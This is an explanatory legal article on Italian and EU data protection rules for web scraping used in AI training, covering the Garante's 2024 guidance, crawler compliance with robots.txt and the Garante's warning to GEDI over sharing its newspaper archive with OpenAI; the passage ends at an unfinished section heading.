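# Italy's Data Protection Authority on Web Scraping for AI Training and the GEDI–OpenAI Agreement

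## Web scraping, data protection law and the Garante's inquiry

Developers of generative AI train their models on huge collections of text and images. Much of this material is copied from public websites, and a good deal of it is about identifiable people. On 22 November 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), announced an inquiry into web scraping, the automated collection and storage of web pages. On 20 May 2024 it adopted an information note (the guidance) with non-binding suggestions for how website operators could keep scrapers out. On 27 November 2024 it sent the newspaper group GEDI a formal notice (the warning) that its plan to share its archives with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was likely to breach data protection law.

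The inquiry and the guidance concern pages that bots copy without permission, while the warning concerns pages that a publisher supplies under contract. The Garante presents all three as preventive work in its annual report, *Relazione annuale 2024* (2025). It wanted to keep personal data out of AI systems, which is easier than removing it later.

The Garante is the independent public body that supervises how companies and public offices in Italy handle personal data. It can advise, warn, order a company to stop, and impose fines. The board that takes its decisions had four members in May 2024, and the Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) lists three: Pasquale Stanzione, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni and Agostino Ghiglia. In 2025 the board took 807 decisions, and the authority answered 4,288 complaints and collected more than €37 million in fines. The Garante briefly blocked ChatGPT in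 Italy in 2023, before it announced the scraping inquiry later that year. Reuters, in *Italy's privacy regulator looks into online data gathering to train AI* (2023), called it one of the most proactive on AI among Europe's 31 national data protection authorities.

### How a web page becomes training data

In a hypothetical case, an Italian town council hires a librarian through a public competition and posts the final ranking on its website, with the name and score of every candidate, including Anna Bianchi, who came fourth.

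A bot is a program that requests web pages automatically, much as a browser does for a person. It starts from a list of addresses, downloads each page and follows the links it finds there. Sooner or later a link leads to the council's site and from there to the ranking. An ordinary bot can collect pages that are open to anyone, but not pages behind a login. Search engines have gathered pages this way for decades, with bots such as Googlebot and Bingbot, and the process is usually called crawling. In the guidance, *Web scraping ed intelligenza artificiale generativa*, the Garante defines scraping as mass crawling combined with storing the results for later analysis and use. The distinction is slight, since a search engine also has to store something to build its index, and the Garante uses "web scraping" for both in the rest of the note.

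A developer typically strips menus, advertisements and code from the stored pages, removes duplicates and spam, filters the remaining text by language or quality, and combines it into a dataset. Training software then uses the dataset to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts the text better. The line about Anna Bianchi is now one among billions, and the dataset need not record why the council published it. The finished model may or may not be able to reproduce her name. Data protection law can apply either way, because copying and storing her details already counts as processing them.

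The company that trains a model often didn't scrape the data itself. The Garante distinguishes direct scraping, where the developer collects the pages, from indirect scraping, where it uses a dataset that someone else has already scraped. Many developers do both. The Garante's examples of outside suppliers are the platform Hugging Face, the German non-profit LAION and Common Crawl, an American non-profit that keeps an open repository of web pages. Some developers also train on data they already hold, such as posts by users of their own social network. Even if the council blocks a particular developer's bot, its ranking can still end up in that developer's training data through Common Crawl's copy of the page.

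It is hard to say how much scraping for AI training takes place. The Garante cites a study by the security company Imperva, which put bots at 49.6% of all internet traffic in 2023 and attributed part of the rise to AI. That figure includes all bots, such as those run by search engines and attackers, so it does not measure scraping for training.

### What the law requires of the publisher and of the collector

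The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. It has no general exemption for publicly available information. Anna Bianchi's name and score are personal data whether they are on the council's server, in Common Crawl's repository or in a developer's dataset.

In January 2024, while the inquiry was running, the Garante applied the same principle outside AI when it approved a code of conduct for Italian employment agencies. Under the code, recruiters may not use a candidate's social media profile merely because it is public. According to the Garante's annual report, agencies may consult only professional networks, and only for facts relevant to the job. People describe their careers on those networks to get hired, which fits a recruiter's purpose, but they use general social networks for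 other reasons.

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. The same data can have several controllers in turn. The council is the controller for publishing the ranking. A developer that copies the ranking for training decides on a new use, so it becomes a controller too. This also applies to a developer that buys or downloads a ready-made dataset. In the resolution adopting the guidance, the *Provvedimento del 20 maggio 2024* (2024), the Garante wrote that controllers keep all their duties whether they obtained scraped data directly or indirectly.

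Every controller needs a legal basis, one of six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. They are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest. The council has an easy answer, since Italian transparency law obliges it to publish rankings. The developer has no such law to point to and no contract with Anna Bianchi, and it can hardly ask everyone named on the web for consent. That leaves legitimate interest, which holds only if three conditions are met:

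- The interest itself must be lawful. Building a commercial product normally passes.
- The processing must be necessary for it. If a developer could train an equally good model after removing names from pages like the ranking, this condition is in trouble.
- The person's rights and interests must not outweigh it. Much turns here on what she could reasonably expect, what harm might follow and what safeguards the developer offers.

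Most of the argument is about the third condition. Anna Bianchi presumably expects neighbours and rival candidates to read the ranking. It is much less clear that she should also expect an AI company to copy it, and she can't object to a use she has never heard of. The Garante similarly said in its resolution that generative AI makes it difficult for people to exercise their rights effectively.

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a controller must collect data for specific purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. The council publishes the ranking so that citizens can check that it hired fairly. In the resolution, the Garante wrote that people and bodies who put personal data online normally do so for purposes other than creating open databases on which third parties can train algorithms. That seems right for town councils, newspapers and most private sites.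 It is harder to say how far the council's purpose binds a stranger who copies the page, because the stranger is a new controller with its own purpose. The principle binds the council more clearly, and the Garante based its guidance on that obligation.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of data, such as data on health, sex life, political opinion, religion and ethnic origin. It forbids processing them unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest is not on the list. If the council carelessly added that Anna Bianchi had competed for a place reserved for disabled applicants, the page would reveal something about her health. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but here the council published it. A developer who uses a bot to collect pages indiscriminately, and never looks at them individually, can't tell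 which sensitive data people made public themselves.

### The inquiry

The Garante announced its inquiry on 22 November 2023, formally adopted it on 21 December and published the notice in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, Italy's official journal, on 18 January 2024. Contributors had 60 days to respond. In the announcement, whose wording the slides in Privacy Academy's *Cittadini digitali e webscraping* reproduce, this period ran from publication on the Garante's website. The official notice, *Avviso di indagine conoscitiva in materia di «webscraping»*, changed the starting point to publication in the Gazzetta, which kept the inquiry open until 18 March 2024.

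The Garante's inquiry covered public and private website operators that make personal data openly available, whether they are established in Italy or only offer services there, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Italian Data Protection Authority launches public consultation on webscraping*. Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, read it as extending to every controller that leaves personal data accessible to AI companies' bots. That would include newspapers, social networks and town councils. The Garante invited trade associations, consumer associations, experts and academics to send comments.

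The stated aim of the Garante's inquiry changed slightly between November and January. In November, the Garante announced that it would examine which security measures sites had adopted, or could adopt, against mass data collection for AI training. A law firm's summary on Mondaq described an investigation to verify whether those measures were adequate, after which the Garante might take urgent action. In the official notice in January, the Garante dropped the word "security" from the description of its aim and asked for observations, comments and practical proposals on the "measures" that operators had taken or could take. It added that contributions would not bind it.

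The reference to security may be only a matter of drafting, but it carries legal weight because Article 32 of the GDPR requires security, and a controller that neglects it can be fined. If failing to stop scrapers were a security failure, every site with a public page of names would risk a fine. The Garante ended its inquiry with advice instead. In its resolution of May 2024, it stated that the suggested measures are not obligations under the GDPR and that each operator should weigh them against cost and the state of the technology. It adopted the guidance under its task of raising public awareness. The guidance treats "malicious" scraping, which exploits weaknesses in a site's systems, as a separate matter to which Article 32 still applies.

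The Garante said in both the resolution and the guidance that it had taken the contributions into account, but it did not name the contributors or say how many there were, either there or in its annual report. The public therefore cannot tell whether the suggestions came from publishers, AI companies or the Garante's own staff, or which proposals the Garante rejected.

### From the collectors to the publishers

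Until then the Garante had acted against those who scrape. Clearview AI, an American company, had built a face-recognition search service on more than 10 billion facial images from public web sources, according to EDRi's *Italian DPA fines Clearview AI for illegally monitoring and processing biometric data* (2022). The summary in the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022) says that on 10 February 2022 the Garante fined the company €20 million, banned it from scraping more images of people in Italy and ordered it to erase the data it held on them. The same summary says the Garante rejected legitimate interest as the company's legal basis and found a breach of purpose limitation. On 17 May 2023 the Garante fined the operator of Trovanumeri, a website that published scraped personal data, €60,000; Enforcement Tracker's *Website operator* records that people had no way to request deletion.

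Both decisions reject the idea that anyone may freely take data because it is public, but they give less guidance on AI training. Clearview existed to identify individuals, and Trovanumeri published their details, whereas a developer of a language model mostly wants the text and collects Anna Bianchi's personal data along with it. That difference could help the developer when its interest is weighed against hers, but it could also hurt the developer's case under the necessity condition if the names add little to the model.

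The Garante's inquiry focused on the websites from which data is scraped. In its guidance, the Garante acknowledged that compliance is usually a question for those who process scraped data, but proposed "a different perspective", that of the operators who make the data available. It did not blame operators for scraping or relieve scrapers of any obligations. It said the lawfulness of scraping for training can only be judged case by case, and did not rule on it.

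The Garante gave no explicit reason for the change of focus, but a fairly good practical one is that the operator is the last party that can act before the copy exists. Once the ranking is in a dataset, Anna Bianchi would have to find out who holds it and then persuade a company, quite possibly abroad, to remove it. The council can act on its own server today, and the Garante observed in the resolution that some AI developers have given operators technical means of excluding their sites.

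There was also some precedent for holding a publisher responsible for scraping. In November 2022 the Irish data protection authority issued a decision against Meta after third parties scraped the data of about 533 million Facebook users, and the Garante refers to it in the guidance. But that case concerned Meta's own search and contact-import tools, whose settings did not comply with the GDPR, whereas a council that posts a ranking because the law requires it has made no comparable mistake.

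The approach is weak because it leaves work to people who gain nothing from AI training and may know little about bots. A large newspaper has engineers for this, but a small town may have only one part-time technician. Public bodies are also limited in what they can block. Italy's anti-corruption authority, ANAC, holds that they may not stop search engines from indexing the transparency sections of their websites, even to prevent scraping, although data protection rules still apply to the personal data there. The council therefore has to keep the page with Anna Bianchi's score open to Google, and can at most try to block bots that don't serve a search engine.

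## What the May 2024 guidance suggests to website operators

In its seven-page guidance, the Garante offers four groups of measures but concedes that none of them can stop scraping completely. The measures are for personal data whose use in AI training the operator considers incompatible with its own reasons for publishing, so an operator first has to decide whether it objects to that use. A company may be happy for its press officers' names to appear in a chatbot's answers, but the town council that published Anna Bianchi's score to show that it hired fairly probably won't want the score to appear there.

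### Logins and contract terms

An operator can put pages behind a login, which stops ordinary bots, though a determined scraper can still register. The Garante calls this a valid precaution but warns operators not to collect more data about their readers than they need. It cites a Finnish decision against an online shop that made customers open an account for a single purchase. A login also requires readers to take an extra step and hand over some data, and the pages normally drop out of search results.

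An operator can also forbid scraping in its terms of service and sue scrapers that ignore the ban for breach of contract. The Garante hopes this will deter some of them. It cites YouTube, whose terms prohibit automated access except with written permission or by public search engines that follow its robots.txt file. Such a clause doesn't inconvenience readers, but the operator can enforce it only after the copying, and must first find out who did it. A bot's owner who never clicked "I agree" can also argue that there is no contract. Even a successful claim belongs to the operator, not to the people whose personal data was scraped.

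### Limiting traffic and obstructing bots

The third group of measures concerns the volume of requests. A server can log the time and IP address of every request. Opening four thousand pages in a minute, rather than four, suggests a bot. The operator can then cap the number of requests it answers, or accept only those from certain addresses, which is called rate limiting. A low cap also shuts out real visitors, such as office workers who share one address. Scrapers can slow down or spread their requests over many addresses. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, note that many bots run on VPNs, which make it easy to switch addresses. Rate limiting gives the council almost no protection, because the whole ranking is on one page and can be copied with a single request.

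The fourth group acts directly on bots. A CAPTCHA requires the visitor to complete a task that only a human is supposed to manage, such as picking out the photos with traffic lights. It annoys readers, can exclude people with disabilities, and also blocks search engines. Kim and colleagues add that recent AI solves CAPTCHAs easily.

Operators can also keep changing a page's HTML, the code that structures it, so that a program looking for a name in a fixed place no longer finds it. Readers barely notice the changes, but making them takes ongoing work. This should help most against scrapers that collect one particular item, such as a shop's prices. It makes little difference to a developer collecting training text, who takes the whole page and discards the code.

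The Garante suggests displaying short pieces of text, such as phone numbers and email addresses, as images. A bot then needs software to recognise the characters, though character recognition is now routine. The Garante acknowledges that readers can no longer copy the text, and blind readers who rely on screen-reading software may be unable to access it at all.

An operator can search its logs for unwanted bots and block them by user agent, the name that a program sends with each request. This doesn't inconvenience readers, and the site enforces the block itself, whereas bots can ignore robots.txt. But the scraper chooses the name, and the Garante notes that it can be missing, uninformative or false.

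### A robots.txt file for the town council

The remaining measure is robots.txt, a text file in which a site tells bots which pages they may visit. If the council wanted to refuse the two training names that the Garante gives as examples, and Common Crawl as well, its file could look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
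```

The slash stands for the whole site and the asterisk for every bot not named above it. Search engines can therefore still index the ranking, as the anti-corruption authority requires.

OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages for training, and says on its crawler page that refusing GPTBot signals that a site's content should not be used for that purpose. Refusing CCBot keeps new copies of a site's pages out of Common Crawl's repository, provided that the bot complies. The Garante lists Google-Extended as a bot, but it is only a name that operators can refuse. According to Google, its usual bots do the crawling, and the name only controls what the company does with the pages. An operator that refuses Google-Extended therefore refuses the use of its pages for training future Gemini models and for "grounding", in which a chatbot bases its answer on web pages. Google will still copy the pages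 for its search engine. Google-Extended does not appear in a site's logs, so an operator cannot use them to find and block it.

Google-Extended also has no effect on Google Search. In June 2026, after an order from the UK's competition authority, Google began testing a separate control for the AI features in its search results, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*.

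OpenAI now uses separate bots for separate jobs, and the council has refused only the one for training, so the others can still collect much of its content. OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search feature, which uses retrieval, meaning that the system looks up text when a user asks and shows or summarises it. ChatGPT-User fetches a page at a user's request, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to it because a person started the request. Somebody who asks ChatGPT about the librarian competition may therefore still get Anna Bianchi's score.

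Bots that the robots.txt file does not name may also access the site. One is Anthropic's ClaudeBot, which the Garante cited in 2024 as a bot whose developer had not clearly stated its purpose. That has since changed, and Kim and colleagues list it as a collector of AI data whose operator promises to respect robots.txt, so the council could usefully add it to the file.

A robots.txt file does nothing about copies that already exist. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines a web-scraped dataset for training models on images and text. The 50 base domains that contributed most account for about 11.6 million samples. Some 5.4 million of these come from sites whose robots.txt blocks GPTBot completely, and 3.1 million from sites that do the same to CCBot. Many of the rules are probably newer than the copies, so the figures don't prove that anyone ignored a refusal. But a developer who downloads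 the dataset today still gets the material. Refusals are now common. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, runs a tracker called *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, in which 41.3% of the sites covered block CCBot.

### Whether AI crawlers obey

The Garante writes in the guidance that compliance with robots.txt rests on an ethical commitment by scrapers because the protocol behind it is not a recognised standard. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the protocol as RFC 9309 in September 2022. This was 20 months before the guidance, so the Garante's premise was out of date. Compliance still rests on an ethical commitment, however, because RFC 9309 specifies how to write and read the file but does not legally bind anyone to follow it.

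To measure how bots behave, Kim and colleagues at Duke University logged about 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites in February and March 2025. They identified 130 bots by the names in their requests. On one busy site, they also tried four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each, starting with the normal file in January. The second version specified a 30-second wait between pages, the third permitted only one directory, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines.

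The researchers calculated the share of each bot's requests that followed the rule. When the whole site was closed, the only permitted request was for robots.txt.

| Bot | Operator | 30-second delay | One directory open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
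| Amazonbot | Amazon | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93.3% | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Applebot | Apple | 84.1% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 39.8% | 0% | 2.8% |

This is fairly good news for an operator that wants to refuse OpenAI or Anthropic altogether. It is less good for one that wants to close only some of its pages, since about 70% of GPTBot's requests went outside the one directory it was allowed to visit. ByteDance makes no promise to respect robots.txt, and Bytespider almost entirely ignored it. Apple does promise to respect it, but Applebot scored 4.3% under the total ban. Kim and colleagues think some results of this kind come from other scrapers using a respectable bot's name. In the total-ban test, 15 of 47 bots never fetched robots.txt.

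The experiment covers one university site and only bots that identify themselves. The table omits scrapers that pose as ordinary browsers, so overall compliance is presumably worse than these figures show.

Kim and colleagues also object that robots.txt requires site owners to keep track of every bot they want to exclude. A part-time technician in a small town is unlikely to manage that. A shared robots.txt rule should make this somewhat easier by letting site owners refuse AI training as a purpose, whichever company's bot is collecting. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that they would honour it. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the proposal, and Anthropic has started to implement it. Rijo reports that Microsoft will begin on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date.

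Nobody honours the shared rule yet. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that no existing rule counts as the shared refusal, not even one addressed to all bots, so the council would have to add a new entry and keep its old ones for now. The proposal is Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed. OpenAI describes the effort as voluntary in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. It should save honest operators and developers some work, but it won't stop bots that already ignore robots.txt.

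### What is advice and what is duty

The measures are not mandatory, but the Garante expects operators to consider them. It concludes the guidance by saying that operators should assess, case by case, when they need to keep personal data away from third-party bots. The relevant factors include the kind of data, the purpose of publishing it, any duty to allow access or reuse, cost and technology.

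An operator that weighs these factors and decides to do nothing has followed the guidance, but one that has never considered the question would have less to show the Garante if it asked. *Innovation Law Insights* (DLA Piper, 2024) describes the text as advisory but a useful benchmark.

The security duty in Article 32 of the GDPR is binding, and the Garante illustrates it with the Irish decision on Meta. Meta's search and contact-import tools could match phone numbers or email addresses to accounts, so scrapers could enter long lists of numbers and collect the matching profiles. The decision covers scraping between May 2018 and September 2019. The Garante had separately warned everyone in Italy that using the leaked data would be unlawful.

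The case is an imperfect example because the Irish authority found breaches of Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, rather than Article 32. It still shows the difference between what a site publishes on purpose and what its tools expose unintentionally. The council means to publish the ranking, but if a bot could also open the candidates' application files by changing a number in the web address, that would be a security failure, which the council could not excuse by saying that the guidance is optional.

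The Garante says the measures are not obligations, but its resolution also reminds operators that they must respect purpose limitation, data minimisation, and integrity and confidentiality. Integrity and confidentiality is the general principle behind Article 32. A complainant could argue that leaving very sensitive pages open to mass copying breaches that principle, even if no particular measure is mandatory. The Garante does not rule this out, though an operator could cite its statement that the measures are not obligations.

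Public bodies have fewer options. The resolution does not change their duties to publish under the transparency decree (no. 33 of 2013) or the rules on open data and reuse (decree no. 36 of 2006). The council can hardly put the ranking behind a login or a CAPTCHA, and turning it into an image would make reuse harder. It can still refuse or block particular bots, and it can limit what it publishes to what the law requires. If it leaves out that Anna Bianchi competed for a place reserved for disabled applicants, bots cannot collect that information from the page.

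One objection is that all of this burdens websites instead of scrapers. The Garante answers that scrapers still have their own duties and that operators are responsible for what they publish in any case. That answer is legally sound, but it doesn't help the council much in practice, because a scraper's duty protects Anna Bianchi only if the scraper respects it or an authority enforces it.

### What the European draft adds

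On 7 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree on common readings of the GDPR, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Unlike the May 2024 guidance, which is addressed to website operators, the draft is addressed to private organisations that scrape, or use scraped data, to develop generative AI.

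Paragraph 37 applies the principle of data minimisation, under which a controller may process only the personal data it needs. Before collecting anything, the controller should exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping through technical measures such as logins, robots.txt files or CAPTCHAs. These are largely the measures the Garante suggested in 2024. If the draft becomes final, scrapers will have to account for a robots.txt refusal when they justify their scraping to an authority, even though the file remains technically easy to ignore.

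A site that has not refused does not thereby agree. In paragraph 45 the EDPB states that the absence of a robots.txt file is not consent by the people whose data is on the site. Silence can still matter when a scraper relies on legitimate interest, because paragraph 64 makes a site's restrictions relevant to what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB gives two examples:

- In example 4, a person uploads data to a freely accessible platform that doesn't prohibit scraping and tells its users that it may happen. They can reasonably expect developers to scrape the data for AI.
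- In example 5, the platform prohibits scraping through robots.txt and CAPTCHAs, and says expressly that it does not allow AI developers to use its users' data. Its users cannot reasonably expect it.

Anna Bianchi fits neither example, since she uploaded nothing. Under paragraph 64, a site's restrictions also make scraping less expected if people are aware of them, but few people ever look at a robots.txt file. It would help if the council also stated its refusal in plain words on the page. The recommendation in paragraph 37 does not depend on what Bianchi knows, so it probably helps her more.

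The draft leaves some practical gaps. The council's file refuses three names and allows everyone else, and the EDPB doesn't say whether a fourth developer should treat that as clear opposition. A refusal of all AI training, like the proposed shared rule, would be much harder to misread. The EDPB also leaves out organisations that scrape and hold datasets for others without intending to train models, as Common Crawl seems to do. It covers developers who reuse such datasets, but doesn't say whether they must check if a site has objected since the copy was made.

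Scraping companies dislike the new role of robots.txt. Sally-Anne Hinfey, legal chief at the scraping company Zyte, argues in *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* that turning a rudimentary 30-year-old standard into a legal barrier would disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. She has a commercial interest, but part of her criticism is fair, because the website operator writes the file and may not want the same things as the people who appear on its pages. The American privacy group EPIC wants the EDPB to go further.

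The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and in mid-November the EDPB still listed only version 1 of the scraping guidelines. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which deal with online platforms, took a year from consultation draft to final adoption. At that pace, the final scraping guidelines would be ready around July 2027.

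## The GEDI–OpenAI agreement and the Garante's warning

GEDI, which publishes *la Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, agreed to supply its journalism to OpenAI, so the guidance's measures for blocking scrapers were irrelevant. The Garante instead had to consider whether a newspaper group may share an archive full of other people's personal data.

### From the agreement to the warning

MediaLaws' *The GEDI-OpenAI Case*, a legal commentary on the warning, dates the agreement to 24 September 2024. GEDI and OpenAI announced it on 26 September, and the Garante responded the same day. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued GPDP statement on monitoring agreements between publishers and OpenAI*, the Garante said it was closely watching this agreement and another between OpenAI and RCS MediaGroup, publisher of *Corriere della Sera*, and might take more specific action.

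The Garante then asked GEDI for information, and GEDI supplied its data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires a controller to write one before starting high-risk processing, describing the planned processing, the risks to the people concerned and how it will protect them. DataGuidance's *Italy* reports that the Garante received the document on 19 November. It showed that personal data, including sensitive data and data about criminal convictions, would go to OpenAI Ireland Ltd.

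The Garante adopted the warning eight days later, on 27 November, and announced it on 29 November. DataGuidance lists five recipients: GEDI News Network, GEDI Periodici e Servizi, GEDI Digital, Monet and Alfemminile. Semeraro's Reuters article, *Italian watchdog warns publisher GEDI against sharing data with OpenAI*, quotes the Garante's press statement that newspaper archives contain the stories of millions of people, and that the sensitive details in them "cannot be licensed without due care" to third parties for AI training.

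The Garante does not seem to have taken a similar step against RCS. In the AI section of its annual report for 2024, it describes the warning to GEDI, without naming the company, but says nothing about RCS.

### Search answers and training

MediaLaws describes two purposes for the agreement. One was to let ChatGPT users search GEDI's news items in real time and get a summary generated by OpenAI's system. The other was to train OpenAI's algorithms and improve its services.

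The companies' announcement is clear only about the display of GEDI's content in ChatGPT. In the version published by OpenAI (2024), ChatGPT users would get attributed quotes, content and links to GEDI's publications, and GEDI's journalism would improve the "relevance and accuracy" of OpenAI's products. That phrase could include training, but it could equally mean that ChatGPT answers better when it can look things up in a newspaper. The announcement mentions neither training nor archives. However, *OpenAI's Italian plan in doubt as watchdog warns GEDI over content deal* (Hersey, 2024), a press report on the warning, describes an agreement to buy access to the archives for training.

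The timing is also a little unclear. In the September announcement, GEDI's chairman, John Elkann, said that ChatGPT users could rely on GEDI's articles "from today". Two months later, the Garante treated the processing as still to come, warning of what would happen if GEDI "were to disclose" the personal data in its archive. Possibly ChatGPT was already using current articles in September but GEDI had not yet shared the archive.

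### What the journalism rules allow

Suppose one of GEDI's papers reported in 2009 that Marco Rinaldi, an accountant, was on trial for fraud, and that the judge had postponed a hearing because Rinaldi was having chemotherapy. The court later acquitted him, but the article is still in the archive.

His illness falls under Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers special categories of personal data. His trial falls under Article 10, which lets a private company process data about criminal convictions and offences only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice has held that Article 10 covers proceedings as well as convictions, so it still applies to the news article despite his acquittal.

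The newspaper could still publish, because Article 85 of the GDPR requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. It lets them exempt journalism from many of the regulation's rules, including Articles 9 and 10 and most of people's rights over their data. Italy does this in Articles 136 to 139 of its privacy code. Journalists may process data about health or criminal matters without the person's consent if they follow their profession's rules of conduct and keep to what is essential for reporting facts of public interest. The chemotherapy explained why the trial had stalled, so the paper had at least an argument for mentioning it.

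Article 136 reserves these allowances for processing that serves exclusively journalistic purposes, or aims exclusively at publishing articles and other forms of expression. If GEDI licensed the report on Rinaldi to another newspaper for reprinting, that would fit fairly easily. Training does not fit, because a developer that uses the report to adjust a model's parameters isn't publishing it.

Retrieval is harder to classify, and the court's case law supports both answers. In *Satamedia* (2008) the court held that an activity can be journalistic if its sole object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, whatever the medium and even if it makes money. An answer in ChatGPT that quotes the report and links to it discloses information to the public. But in *Google Spain* (2014) the court said that a web publisher's processing may count as journalistic while a search engine's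 does not appear to, and ChatGPT's search feature is much closer to Google than to a newspaper. GEDI's best argument would be that it remains the publisher and ChatGPT is only another way of reaching readers. That might cover GEDI's part in retrieval, but it would help OpenAI less, because OpenAI writes the summary.

### The Garante's reasoning, step by step

GEDI had named legitimate interest, specifically its interest in journalism, as its legal basis. According to DataGuidance, the Garante did not find it clear enough how this could also justify giving the data to OpenAI and letting OpenAI train on it. MediaLaws adds that the Garante looked at who would process the data and for what purpose, since OpenAI is not a news organisation and GEDI would have no part in the training and no control over it. Retrieval has some connection with journalism, because a reader who asks about old fraud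 trials may end up on *la Repubblica*'s website. In training, however, the report on Rinaldi would help a general-purpose model predict text, whether or not the user wants news.

This objection is sound, but GEDI could probably have avoided it by drafting its assessment differently. A company can also rely on a third party's legitimate interest. The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 repeat its view that developing a conversational assistant may be a legitimate interest. GEDI could have relied on OpenAI's interest in developing one, or on its own interest in earning money from its archive. It would still have had to show that the processing was necessary and weigh those interests against Rinaldi's.

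Legitimate interest is not among the exceptions in Article 9, as the Garante pointed out, so it cannot justify passing on the fact that Rinaldi had chemotherapy, and better drafting would not have changed that. Explicit consent is an exception, but MediaLaws considers it practically impossible to get from everyone in a newspaper archive, and people could withdraw it later. Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but Rinaldi had not done this with his illness. This argument, the strongest part of the warning, applies to both retrieval and training unless the journalism rules cover one of them.

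The Garante also cited Article 10, under which GEDI would need a law authorising it to transfer data about Rinaldi's trial. It is hard to think of such a law outside the journalism rules.

The Garante also cited Articles 13 and 14, under which a controller must tell people what it does with their data. Rinaldi presumably knows that the newspaper wrote about him, but he has no reason to think that the report might go to an AI company, for either use. GEDI could hardly write to millions of people, many of whom it has no address for. Under Article 14, which covers data obtained from someone other than the person concerned, a controller need not inform people individually if that would take disproportionate effort. In the draft guidelines, the EDPB says that developers who scrape can rely on this exception in some cases, depending on the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards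 in place, but must then at least publish the information. GEDI could do the same with a prominent notice in its papers, well before any transfer. However, Article 13 applies to people who gave their data to the newspaper directly, for instance in an interview, and it has no exception for disproportionate effort.

The last point concerns the right to object, which lets a person demand that a controller stop processing their data on the basis of legitimate interest unless it has compelling grounds to continue. MediaLaws reports that, in the Garante's view, GEDI could not guarantee this right because people could exercise it only against OpenAI. This may be tolerable for retrieval, since OpenAI can remove the report on Rinaldi from its search index so that later answers don't draw on it. But an objection to training has to arrive early because, as the EDPB notes, personal data cannot easily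 be deleted from a model once it has been trained.

This step is the most open to argument. The EDPB says in paragraph 19 of the draft that someone who scrapes a dataset is not, in principle, responsible for what an AI developer later does with it. If the same holds for a licence, GEDI is responsible for the transfer and OpenAI for the training, so objections to training would naturally go to OpenAI. The Garante's point is more convincing for the transfer itself. Without much difficulty, GEDI could offer people a way to object before it sends anything, and could require OpenAI by contract to act on later objections.

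### Could any licence be lawful?

Guido Vetere thought the Garante had simply done what it had to do. In a December 2024 exchange with Carlo Blengino on a mailing list of the Nexa Center, an internet research centre at the Polytechnic of Turin, he argued that newspapers publish sensitive data under the right to report the news, so they can't pass it to third parties for different uses without the consent of the people concerned. He thought this would be true even if OpenAI could correct mistakes about those people.

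The problem with this position is its breadth. Any large newspaper's archive contains many details about people's illnesses, religious beliefs, party memberships and trials. If one such detail makes a transfer unlawful, no commercial developer could ever find a legal basis for training on the archive, whether it licensed the articles or scraped them. Some people see this as a sign that the GDPR is the wrong law for regulating AI companies.

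The conclusion seems roughly right under current law for a complete, unfiltered archive, but it is too broad to apply to all licences. In an exchange with Borroni Barale on the same list, Blengino pointed out that the law allows and even encourages research with special categories of data, given proper precautions. That would not help OpenAI build a commercial product, but it might help a university. GEDI could also leave out court reports and articles about private individuals' health, or replace names before the transfer. Software can do much of this, though it will miss some cases. The Garante objected to licensing "without due care", which suggests that it did not regard every licence as unlawful.

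The warning would also have been more useful if the Garante had distinguished more clearly between retrieval and training. Retrieval keeps the source visible, can bring in corrections, and has a plausible connection to journalism. But OpenAI still has to receive and index the articles, which is itself processing, and retrieval can harm Rinaldi more directly. A model trained on billions of pages may never reproduce one local story from 2009, but a search tool can find it and show his next employer that he stood trial for fraud. The tool may also miss the acquittal if a different paper reported it.

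MediaLaws also claims that the agreement conflicts with Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, which lets providers of high-risk AI systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias, on strict conditions. One condition is that no other party gets access to the data, and MediaLaws argues that OpenAI's access to GEDI's archive violates it. But Article 10(5) is a narrow permission whose conditions bind only those who use it, so the fact that GEDI and OpenAI could not have relied on it doesn't mean they breached it. MediaLaws accepts that ChatGPT is not inherently a high-risk system, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted the archive to correct bias. The rules on high-risk systems also did not yet apply in November 2024.

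### Special categories collected by accident

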